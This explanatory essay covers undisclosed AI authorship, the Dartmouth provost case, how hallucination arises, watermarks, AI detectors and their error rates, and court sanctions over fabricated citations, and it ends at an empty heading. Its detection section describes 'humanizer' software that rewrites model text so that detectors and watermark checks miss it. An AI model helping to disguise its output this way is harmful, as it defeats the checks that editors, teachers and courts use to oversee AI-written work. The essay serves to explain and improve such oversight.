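# Undisclosed AI authorship and accountability for model outputs

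## What fronting is and what accountability requires

Human fronting of AI work, or fronting, means presenting work as one's own without disclosing that an AI model substantially produced it. In August 2026 The Washington Post ran a column by Santiago Schnell, then provost (chief academic officer) of Dartmouth College, about AI cheating at universities. The news outlet Semafor put guest columns from major newspapers through an AI detector, which estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it, and the detector flagged Schnell's. He replied that he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and that the thinking was his own, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026).

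A committee appointed by Dartmouth's president read the logs of Schnell's university account with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, instead of using detectors. Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) reports the committee's finding that Schnell had Claude substantially edit the manuscript, troubleshoot computer code and generate figures while he was revising a chemistry paper. He disclosed none of this to the journal, although its rules required him to, and he also broke the newspaper's disclosure policy. Schnell resigned on 28 October. His lawyer questioned the fairness of the process, according to IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns After Investigation* (2026).

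### Where the boundary runs

Fronting occurs when a model substantially produced a work and the front (the person or organisation whose name is on it) did not disclose this. Disclosed use is not fronting, even if readers object to it. In February 2023 Vanderbilt University emailed its students about a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, and a line in tiny type at the bottom credited ChatGPT with the paraphrase. Students were angry and the university apologised (Anderson, 2026, *What if I told you the ‘AI slop’ debate*). The email may have been tactless, but it was not fronting because Vanderbilt had disclosed ChatGPT's role.

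"Substantially" is the harder condition. Anwar, a research consultant writing for the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, sorts uses by task. Proofreading, grammar correction and rephrasing for clarity generally need no disclosure, but generating a whole introduction or turning notes into a complete draft requires it. Anwar admits that cases in between are unclear. For example, a researcher who has a model rewrite a results section to sound more authoritative could call it language improvement.

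Word counts can't settle whether a model "substantially produced" a work. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, points out that a person may write every sentence while a model supplies the central angle, or may have a model write most of the text from a plan the person had already formed. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, offers a more useful test, which separates routine delegation, such as formatting and language editing, from cognitive delegation, where the author uses the model's output as a basis for choosing a hypothesis, a method or an interpretation. The same task can be either kind. Having a model collect candidate references is routine if the author then assesses each source, but cognitive if the author treats the list as the literature. A sensible reading of "substantially produced" covers both prose and judgement, so that a work counts as the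 model's if either came mostly from the model.

By that reading, the Dartmouth case is borderline. The logs show that Schnell asked Claude for a referee's report on his paper, for corrections made directly in the files, and for any scientific problem that should stop him submitting it, all of which goes well beyond checking grammar. But the committee found only that AI "meaningfully" altered his writing, which is a lower bar than producing it, and Schnell maintained in The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as 'AI-written'* (2026) that AI was no "substitute" for his judgement or authorship. The case is relevant to anyone drafting a rule because a publisher's policy, a log and a missing disclosure were enough to establish a breach, without anyone having to decide whose paper it was.

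An invented author, unlike a front, is a byline and biography that belong to no real person, which someone uses to place AI-generated work. In an intermediate case, the name is real but its owner doesn't know it is being used. According to *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer's byline* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Ben Touati left the gaming news site Esports Insider in March 2026, and months later 28 casino articles appeared under his byline on its German-language sites. Touati says he wrote none of them. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI authors, cites a similar case in scholarship, in which an AI-generated article ran under a real researcher's name without the researcher's knowledge. Neither person is a front, because neither presented the work. Using a real person's name this way creates the same accountability problem as inventing one, and it also directs complaints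 to someone who had no part in the work.

### Why a model's errors are hard to see

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which sequences of words are probable. It responds to a request (a prompt) by producing probable text, which is often true. False content presented as fact, such as a court case or a quotation that does not exist, is called a hallucination.

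In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain where these errors come from. In May 2025 they asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that has rarely seen a particular birthday in its training data can only produce a plausible date.

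They turn this into a mathematical bound. After the first stage of training, on the text corpus, the share of errors in what the model writes must be at least about twice its error rate when sorting an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. (The exact bound subtracts two terms. One is small when wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where there are 364 wrong answers for every correct one. The other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated.) For patternless facts, this implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

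Later training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical one that says it is unsure. Hallucination isn't inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but a model that guesses writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. Giving a model the right document doesn't guarantee an accurate output either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that older summarising systems often strayed from the text they were summarising. Finding such errors requires verification, which means checking the output against the sources or facts it relies on before anyone uses it. A reader who believes that a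 careful person wrote the work may see no reason to check it, even if the person presenting it never did.

### Four parts of accountability

Accountability is usually defined as a relationship between an agent and a forum. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025), the agent is accountable to the forum if the forum can request information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun's example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let twenty-five barons demand redress from the king and enforce it with arms. For a piece of writing, the forum may be a court, a journal editor, an employer or the readers. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, also includes identifying the actor, which has to happen before any questioning.

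Accountability for work that a model may have produced has four parts. First, the forum must be able to identify a real person or organisation behind the work. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), writing about software agents, observes that one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail "and still have no defendant". Second, that person must know what the model did, from which prompts, and what anybody checked. Third, they must be able to explain the claims and correct them, a capacity that Mirończuk calls authorial warrant. This requires better reasons than "the model said so", though not the ability to redo the model's work from scratch. Fourth, they must bear a consequence if the work is bad, because, as Kun insists, accountability requires a sanction.

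A model cannot fill these roles. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), the obstacles include the lack of any meaningful way to sanction an AI system and the system's inability to bear moral responsibility. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) reports that the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, bars AI tools from authorship on similar grounds. Any accountability for a model's work must therefore come from people, and how much remains depends on what they did before putting a name on it.

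| | A real person signs it unread | A real person signs it after checking | The author does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone identifiable | Yes | Yes | Not through the byline; perhaps the publisher |
| Knows how the work was made | Only that a model made it | Yes, but outsiders don't | Whoever set up the byline, if anyone can find them |
| Can explain and correct it | Can correct an error once others find it; cannot explain it | Yes, for the parts they checked | Only if the publisher steps in |
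| Bears a consequence | Yes, if the error comes to light | Yes, if the error comes to light | The publisher at most |

When someone signs a model's output without reading it, the two parts of accountability that are easiest to see from outside remain, because there is still a name on the work and a person to punish. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, were punished in 2023 after filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. But the signer is left with what Ye calls "unowned judgment", which means having formal responsibility for a conclusion that a model largely shaped and that the signer cannot defend.

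Signing after checking can preserve all four, but only for the parts that were checked. Someone who read every cited source but never ran the statistical code can answer for the citations but not for the numbers. Another problem is that only the front knows how the work was made. Schnell handed over his university laptop but not the logs of the personal AI accounts he used for his writing. When he wrote to the chemistry journal in October to acknowledge AI help, he named ChatGPT and left out Claude. The committee could compare that letter with the university's own logs, but most readers and editors have no such logs.

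### Ghostwriters and ghost authors

People have long put their names to other people's prose. Anderson traces the word "ghostwriting" to a 1908 Nebraska newspaper story about an anonymous writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with a book. Fronting resembles ghostwriting in that the named person takes credit for sentences they did not write, and readers who find out often feel cheated. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, a Virginia Law Review article, states that failing to disclose a ghostwriter is not actionable, but argues that AI is different.

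A ghostwriter typically signs a warranty that the text is original, and often takes the blame for mistakes. Kristi Noem, the former US homeland security secretary, blamed hers for a passage in her memoir about meeting the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. The physician David Agus blamed his for plagiarism in his popular science books. Fairly or not, they blamed people with reputations of their own, who could be asked what the client had told them and could contradict the client's account. When someone blames a chatbot, the responsibility returns to the person who used it. A model asked why it wrote a sentence will generate an answer, but that answer is as prone to hallucination as the original text. The closest substitute for a ghostwriter's testimony is the conversation log, if somebody kept it.

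Science is stricter about human ghostwriting. It treats ghost authorship, a substantial contribution by an uncredited and often paid person, as a breach of ethics because a paper's author list is supposed to show who contributed and who answers for the result. Anwar calls undisclosed drafting by a model the new ghost authorship. That seems right as a description of the deception, but the remedy is different. When editors discover a human ghost author, COPE suggests adding the missing name to the author list. Editors can't list a model as an author, so the remaining options are a statement of what the model did, a rewrite, or retraction.

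An older remedy may work better here. In the late nineteenth century, a sculptor went to court to rebut a claim that an assistant had made his works, and the judge had him model a bust on the spot. Anwar proposes a similar test for manuscripts, in which authors who cannot defend a section's core claims or trace its sources must rewrite it or substantiate it in full.

### Whether a signature is enough

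One side of the central dispute holds that whoever signs a text is responsible for it, however it was produced, and that the method is the author's own business. Schnell took this side in a statement to the student newspaper, quoted in The Floating Continent's *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026): "I am fully responsible for any text under my signature." This is a respectable position. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose account Mirończuk discusses, describes a "distant writing" in which the human sets the requirements, curates the model's output and remains accountable for the literary work. Levy, whom Mirończuk also discusses, notes that in large scientific collaborations often nobody can answer for the whole paper. Levy is arguing against the ban on AI authors, but the point also supports the view that critics hold AI-assisted work to a standard that human teams don't meet.

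Disclosing AI use can also make readers trust a work less. Mirończuk cites an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 lay participants in the US thought it less acceptable for a researcher to delegate work to a language model than to a PhD student, and expected less accurate results. They had no information about how anyone had verified the output. A careful author who discloses may therefore be distrusted because other people are careless. Many members of the public seem to think they can put their name to work a model generated for them. In a survey of 7,200 adults by the AI company Use.AI, 69% thought people could present AI-generated material as their own if they had written the prompt and approved the result, according to TechRadar's *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*. A vendor's poll is weak evidence, and in this one 54% also wanted AI-based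 work clearly marked.

The opposing view is that readers and overseers need to know how a text was produced as well as whose name is on it. One argument for this is fairness. Dartmouth's honour code requires students to acknowledge generative AI in coursework, and Palmer (2026), in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use*, reports that students and faculty held Schnell to the same standard. The college's president, Sian Leah Beilock, wrote in Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) that leaders must model the transparency they expect of students and scholars. The stronger argument is practical, since an editor who knows that a model drafted the literature review knows to check that the references exist.

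Which side is right depends on what the forum is trying to do. Someone who lost money by trusting a false column wants a person to hold to account, and a signature provides one. But a signature is almost no use to an editor deciding which manuscripts need their citations checked by hand, or to a regulator trying to learn whether one model keeps making the same mistake under many different names. A bare admission of AI use is not enough information either. "AI was used for manuscript preparation" could describe a spelling check or the paper's whole conceptual frame, and it leaves open whether the author can defend any of the paper.

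How much harm concealment does is partly an empirical question, and three questions bear on it. First, does fronting hide model failures? An invented citation may be recorded as one person's carelessness, with no record of the model's part in it. Second, does fronting distort estimates of what AI can do? People may get credit for a model's work, and AI help may enter human baselines, the scores of supposedly unaided people against which researchers compare models. Third, does fronting complicate liability? An injured party may be unable to show whether the fault lay with the signer, the model's developer or somebody in between.

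## Establishing whether a model wrote a piece of work

The Dartmouth committee could read its provost's logs, but an editor, teacher or judge usually starts with only the text and a suspicion about it. They might find evidence ranging from a chatbot's stray remark left in the text to a score from an AI detector. The most convincing kinds of evidence are also the hardest to obtain.

### Traces in the text

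People who paste a model's output into their work sometimes include its remarks to the user, such as "Here is a rewritten version". A leftover remark is close to proof that a chatbot produced the passage next to it, and that nobody read the passage carefully afterwards. It doesn't show how much of the rest of the work came from a model, or which co-author pasted it.

Models rarely leave conversational remarks in the text they produce. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts and found conversational openings or closing remarks in 349 of 91,953 results, or 0.4%. They had told the models to return only the abstract, so casual users may get more of these remarks. But one careful rereading is enough to remove them, so their absence is not evidence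 that a person wrote the text.

A citation to a source that does not exist is the next strongest sign. Models invent references just as they invent other facts, such as birthdays, and a nonexistent journal article with plausible authors, a volume and page numbers is hard to explain as a human slip. But people also garble titles, copy faulty references from other bibliographies and cite web pages that later disappear, so a checker should look at the journal's own contents page before calling an article invented. The safest conclusion from an invented source is that nobody verified it, which is a fault whether a person or a model wrote the text. The preprint repository arXiv bases penalties on this kind of evidence. Someone presenting a model's work as their own can avoid exposure by looking up every reference, but this also does some of the checking that readers wanted.

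### Records and answers

A provenance record (drafts, version history, prompts and model logs) can show the order in which the ideas and the wording appeared. The AI research conference NeurIPS used such records in 2026 for its position papers, which argue for a point of view. Its rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. For 123 submissions with strong but not decisive signs of a breach, NeurIPS (2026) asked for a version history with three marked points: before AI, just after the heaviest AI edits, and as submitted. The authors had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

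Someone can fake a document's revision history by retyping a model's text by hand, or keep their use of the model out of the record by using a private account. Honest writers who draft in one program and paste into another can look guilty, because the history shows the finished text arriving all at once. Few people keep records of their writing unless someone tells them to.

Without records, one can ask the author specific questions, as a US appeals court did with a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian*. For example, one might ask why the author chose this method over the obvious alternative, or what the third source says about the point it supports. Good answers show that the person understands the work, which matters for accountability, but they don't show who wrote it, since anyone can study a model's text before the meeting. Bad answers may come from nerves, a poor memory or speaking in a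 second language. The most useful result is often an admission, or a statement that the records contradict.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's maker builds into its text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A model writes a word at a time, choosing among likely candidates, such as "overcast" or "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". Ordinarily a random number determines the choice, but in a watermarked model, a secret key combined with the preceding few words determines it. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices fit it. A few matches could occur by chance, but a long run of them is very unlikely to.

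The watermark depends on Claude having free choices between words, so it is weak in short passages, factual statements and computer code. A text Claude has proofread may carry almost no watermark because nearly all the words are still the person's. A translation carries it throughout because Claude chose every word, even if a human made the whole argument in another language. Anthropic accepts that a watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

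EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, though older systems had until 2 December, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. CEPA reports that Google watermarks Gemini's text, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that its watermarking would extend to text in the EU from 5 October. Editing quickly weakens a text watermark. Hemmer's *UvA investigates impact of AI watermarks on its own chatbot* cites OpenAI's own figures, which show that changing 10% of the words cut detection of ChatGPT's watermark from 92% to 66%.

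Each company's watermark key detects only text from that company's models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the company's detector as a private preview, open to approved bodies such as regulators, news media and educational organisations. If a test finds no watermark, the text may still have come from another company's model or an older one, or someone may have rewritten it. A watermark in a long text may be better evidence of a model's involvement than anything the author says in an interview. It is less useful for judging a case, because few people can test for it and it doesn't show what the author understood or checked.

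### How a detector reaches a score

An AI detector needs no key. Its maker collects texts that people wrote, has models write similar ones, and trains a program to tell the two groups apart. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how Pangram, a commercial detector, was trained on human samples paired with closely matching AI texts. Because the paired texts share the same subject matter, the program has to learn differences in style.

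Someone must then choose a threshold. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts held out of its training. A lower threshold would catch more AI text but lead to more false accusations. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first decide what false-positive rate it can tolerate, then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that limit.

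According to NeurIPS, Pangram divides a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags any window above 0.75. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that a model wrote every word or that the result is certain. When NeurIPS reran the same submissions with windows of about 100 words, the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. The smaller windows also made the test less sensitive. Ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT all scored 100% with the default windows, but none did with the smaller ones.

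### What independent tests found

Pangram's makers report a false-positive rate of about 0.001% on news text, or one article in 100,000. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) repeats that figure, but Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who introduced Pangram, co-wrote the paper. Tests by outside researchers are a better guide, although some of those researchers thank Pangram's makers for access to the software.

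The cleanest way to measure false positives is to use text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, did this with application essays for a US master's programme. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, did it with journal abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and also tested AI-edited text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports results for a newer version of Pangram on web pages from a control period. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a small test on human texts from a standard benchmark and unedited output from three recent models.

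| Outside test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno, scientific abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 20% to 94% of AI rewrites, depending on the model |
| Karr and colleagues, journal abstracts | Pangram 3.2 | 0 of 306 | 97% if written from the article; 64% to 80% if AI-edited; 2% to 3% after disguising software |
| Karr and colleagues, journal abstracts | GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 84% to 85% if written from the article; 38% to 49% if AI-edited; 4% after disguising software |
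| Isley and colleagues, admissions essays | Pangram | 0.1% or less | Not measured |
| Isley and colleagues, admissions essays | GPTZero, high confidence only | 0.1% to 0.3% | Not measured |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 71% of non-English texts |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 200 | 100% of unedited output |

The better commercial detectors rarely flag ordinary human prose as AI-written. Small samples are limited evidence of this, since finding no errors in 200 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. However, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and found that Originality.ai, also a commercial product, wrongly flagged more human text than the others. Pangram's false-positive rate would also have been higher, at 1.4% to 2.8%,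 if Isley and colleagues had counted essays it labeled "mixed".

Missed AI text is the bigger problem, and new models make it worse. The detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained caught almost all text from models they had been trained on. When trained only on a company's earlier models, they caught 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had shifted most from their predecessors'. Pangram missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A detector's past accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how well it detects text from newer models.

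Software sold as "humanizers" rewrites AI text to escape detection. Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that the detector Pangram performed well on text rewritten by one such product, StealthGPT. A year later, Karr and colleagues used another, Undetectable AI, and almost all the rewritten text evaded both Pangram and GPTZero. Someone who pays to disguise AI text may therefore be less likely to be flagged than an honest author who asks a model to improve their prose.

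An honest author's risk of being flagged depends on how a model edited the text. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to rewrite abstracts so that they read better and sounded more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. NeurIPS tried narrower requests on ten passages, and Pangram flagged none of those a model had only proofread or lightly copy-edited. Ten passages is a small sample, but the two results are compatible if the risk depends on the amount of rewording.

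Earlier work cited by Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors flagged people writing in a second language more often, but Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken English tests. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many students, so this finding may not apply to beginners. Second-language writers also have more reason to use AI for translation or polishing, and a detector can flag the result even if the ideas are all their own.

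### What a flag is worth

A false-positive rate is the chance of a flag given that a person wrote the text. Someone judging a case needs the reverse, the chance that a model wrote the text given that the detector flagged it. Bayes' rule gives this from the sensitivity *s*, the false-positive rate *f* and the base rate *p*, which is the share of AI-generated texts among all those checked:

P(AI-generated | flagged) = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

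Suppose a detector flags 95% of AI-generated articles and 1% of human-written ones. Russell and colleagues estimated that about 9% of US newspaper articles were at least partly AI-generated. At that rate, the detector would flag 855 of the 900 AI-generated articles in a sample of 10,000 and 91 of the 9,100 human-written ones, so a flag would be right about 90% of the time. If the rate were 1%, closer to the 0.7% they found for news at three leading national papers, the detector would flag 95 AI-generated articles and 99 human-written ones, and a flag would be right about 49% of the time.

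Nakajima and Mizuno measured a false-positive rate of 1 in 5,000 for Pangram, which would raise the second figure to 98%. But that rate applies only to text that no model has written or edited. Where the rules allow AI polishing, flagging a polished text is also a false accusation. Suppose 9% of texts break the rules, another 10% have had permitted polishing, and the detector flags 64% of the polished ones. Even with a 1% false-positive rate on the remaining texts, only about 54% of flagged texts would break the rules.

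Repeated testing also produces more false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a student who hands in 40 essays written without AI has about a one-in-three chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent. Using more detectors also adds false positives if a single flag is enough to count. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each set to a 1% error rate, the detectors together flagged 12% of human-written abstracts.

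### A student's case in court

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin's detector, which many universities use, gave the essay an AI score of 100%. His professor gave it zero and reported him. According to Newsday, the university also considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby's parents ran it through two other detectors, which both gave a 0% chance of AI authorship.

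The professor asked Newby about Grammarly, which corrects grammar and can also generate text. Newby said that AI had not fabricated the essay but that he had used Grammarly, according to the professor. Newby's account is that he denied using Grammarly to write the essay. Both accounts could be true. The university would have learned more by asking which function he had used, and on which sentences.

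Adelphi found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The official who issued that finding then rejected his appeal. On 28 January 2026, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), annulled the finding as arbitrary and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The professor had emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and Marber held that this undermined the charge. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the two contrary detector results and offered him no real appeal.

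According to Newsday, Adelphi had argued that Turnitin was reliable and that the professor had also considered the essay's content. Marber did not decide whether Turnitin was right or who wrote the essay. The ruling's procedural lesson is that a university that relies on a detector has to consider the student's evidence against it, even if that evidence is only another detector's result.

Students in Britain have also won appeals over AI detection. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the student ombudsman, the OIA, upheld a complaint because a university had not properly considered a student's essay planning. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The OIA also upheld an appeal by an international student who had received a zero after Turnitin flagged their work. The student admitted using Grammarly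 but had believed it was allowed.

### Contribution and checking

Karr and colleagues describe two students, one who works out the claims and has a model improve the language, and another who has the model write everything. A detector may flag both, so even a correct finding that a model was involved does not show how much the person contributed or checked. *Why "100% AI-Generated" Is a Verdict, Not a Fact* (2026), an opinion post on a Springer Nature site, proposes asking who introduced the ideas, whether the person could check and overrule the model, and who will answer for the claims. Only drafts, logs and the author's own explanations help much in answering the first two questions.

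This makes some rules hard to enforce. A journal that allows polishing but forbids generation cannot tell from a detector's score which one took place. NeurIPS acknowledges that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly often look the same as those who break its policy, and it puts the burden of proof on the authors. It rejected 178 submissions without the usual right of appeal, 77 of them on the score alone. Given Pangram's record on human text, probably few of those papers were written without AI. It is more likely that NeurIPS wronged an author who did the thinking, checked every line and let a model do too much of the rewording. That may be tolerable for a conference rejection, since the author can submit elsewhere, but not for a misconduct finding that stays on someone's record.

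### Evidence for a question, a correction and a penalty

1. A question needs only one reasonable sign, and a detector flag or a watermark is enough. Save the text, the score, the date and the detector's version, because a later version may give a different result. Ask which tools the author used, for which passages and how they checked the output, and request drafts and logs. Don't announce a conclusion yet.
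2. A correction to the content needs proof that a statement is false or a source does not exist, and no finding about AI. To add a missing disclosure, get the author's admission or a record showing the use.
3. A penalty needs a rule that was in force at the time and evidence of the specific thing it forbids. If the offence is unchecked work, an invented source may be enough once the author has had a chance to explain it. If the offence is having a model write the work, look for an admission, logs or drafts, or leftover chatbot text that the author cannot explain. A detector score, even from several detectors, should not be enough by itself, and neither should a watermark where the rules allow translation or editing. The author must see the evidence and be able to answer it, and someone who did not make the original decision should hear any appeal.

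## Court filings with invented authorities

The best-documented cases of fronting come from courts. Legal arguments cite earlier decisions by name, volume and page, so anyone can check whether those decisions exist. The opposing side has a reason to check, because exposing a fake weakens the argument and can also bring in money. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found fake citations in their filing. Judges also publish what they find, often with the lawyer's explanations and their own reasons for disbelieving them, while a newspaper or an employer can deal with such a case in private.

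These checks may miss fake citations when the opponent also relies on a model. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a judge who removed the lawyers from a case after learning that both sides had used AI. The checks also won't reveal AI use by a lawyer who corrects the model's citations before filing. Court decisions are therefore good evidence about unchecked AI work, but they don't reliably show how much AI-written work lawyers file.

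The first case to attract wide attention was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned these, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to their client and to every real judge whose name was on a fake opinion.

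### How the Fifth Circuit questioned a lawyer

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, established without a detector, a watermark or any logs that a lawyer had used AI. The original lawsuit concerned identity theft. A trial judge had ordered the claimant's lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 for suing without a proper investigation, and they appealed. Heather Hersh, another lawyer at the firm, signed the reply brief. The appeal succeeded in January 2026, but by then the judges had noticed that the brief's quotations did not match the cases.

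On 18 December 2025 the court issued a show-cause order, which requires someone to explain why they should not be punished. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Fifteen of the quotations were plausible sentences attributed to real cases, and one was attributed to the opposing party's brief. In one of the misstatements, Hersh wrote that a case had reversed a penalty when it had upheld one. In another, she wrote that the other side had never served a formal motion for sanctions, although it had.

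The court asked Hersh whether and how she had verified the brief. She replied, without mentioning AI, that she had "relied on publicly available versions of the cases". The judges found her answer not credible and sent more questions.

| Question | Hersh's answer | How the court assessed it |
|---|---|---|
| When did she learn of the errors? | When the show-cause order arrived | It had no reason to doubt this |
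| Which public versions had she used? | Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex | Google Scholar has no case summaries. The court read the summaries on the next three sites and found none of the false quotations. The last two are AI products |
| Did she use AI, and how did she check the citations? | Yes, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs | It did not believe her about the extent. She described no checks of her factual claims, so it concluded she had made none |
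| Why were facts about the lawsuit itself wrong? | She gave no explanation of how public sources could have caused this | It counted two such errors |
| How did summaries lead to false quotations? | She mistook paraphrases for the cases' own words | She did not produce a single such summary, and the court could not find one |

The question about the lawsuit's own facts was probably the hardest to answer. A faulty case summary might explain a misquoted precedent, but no legal database would contain a made-up quotation from the other side's brief. The questions about sources were also useful because the court could check the answers. If the judges had asked only "Did you use AI?", they would have received the answer about long paragraphs and had little evidence to test it against.

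The court found that a model had drafted much, if not all, of the brief and that Hersh had failed to check it. It thought she had probably also used AI to write her response to the show-cause order. The court never identified which product had generated the quotations, and it did not need to, because the penalty was for filing unchecked text and then misleading the court about it.

Hersh had to pay $2,500. Elrod writes that the court would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Her record may also have counted against her. In June 2025 a judge in another case found that she had acted recklessly and said he trusted she had learned the importance of diligence and candour.

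### When the lawyer admits it

Nine days before the *Fletcher* order, another federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had admitted citing cases generated by ChatGPT. Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland attorney representing herself, was suing Frontier Airlines after it left her off an overbooked flight. The judges could not find seven of the cases in her brief and ordered her to supply copies or explain. She said that ChatGPT had generated all seven and that she had not verified them. In *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* (2026), the Tenth Circuit credited her candour and remorse but ordered her to pay Frontier $1,000 and referred her to Maryland's disciplinary authority.

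She was only partly candid. She suggested that AI tools had a built-in algorithm that made them fetch the wrong cases on purpose, and she complained that she had not seen Frontier's corrected brief, which pointed out the fabricated citations. The court noted that the brief had been on its electronic docket for more than six months before the show-cause order, and said the fact that others could have caught her errors sooner did not excuse her.

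The penalties in the two cases, $1,000 for honesty and $2,500 for evasion, do not reliably show how much candour helps. Amarsingh also got a disciplinary referral, which the order in *Fletcher* does not include and which could cost a lawyer far more than the $1,500 difference. The Tenth Circuit made allowance, too, for how new lawyers' use of AI was when she filed her brief in January 2025. A wider set of cases supports the idea that candour helps. The table draws on entries by Charlotin and on summaries of court orders by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

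| Case | Response once challenged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Keaau v. Lawrence*, Hawaii, May 2025 | Admitted delegating the motion and not checking it | $100 |
| *Ramirez v. Humala*, New York, May 2025 | Admitted it quickly, apologised and changed the firm's procedures | $1,000 |
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, June 2023 | Stood by the cases and supplied fake copies | $5,000 and letters to the judges named |
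| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, November 2023 | Had found the problem before the hearing, kept quiet and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, 90 days of it served |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing AI use and apologising | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported | $110,204 |

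The comparison is rough, because the cases also differ in how many citations were false and in whether the sum includes the other side's legal fees. But several of the judges said that the lawyer's response affected the penalty. The *Couvrette* court called the silent deletion a cover-up. In *Lnu*, the court told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side at once and to disclose its source.

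### How many cases there are

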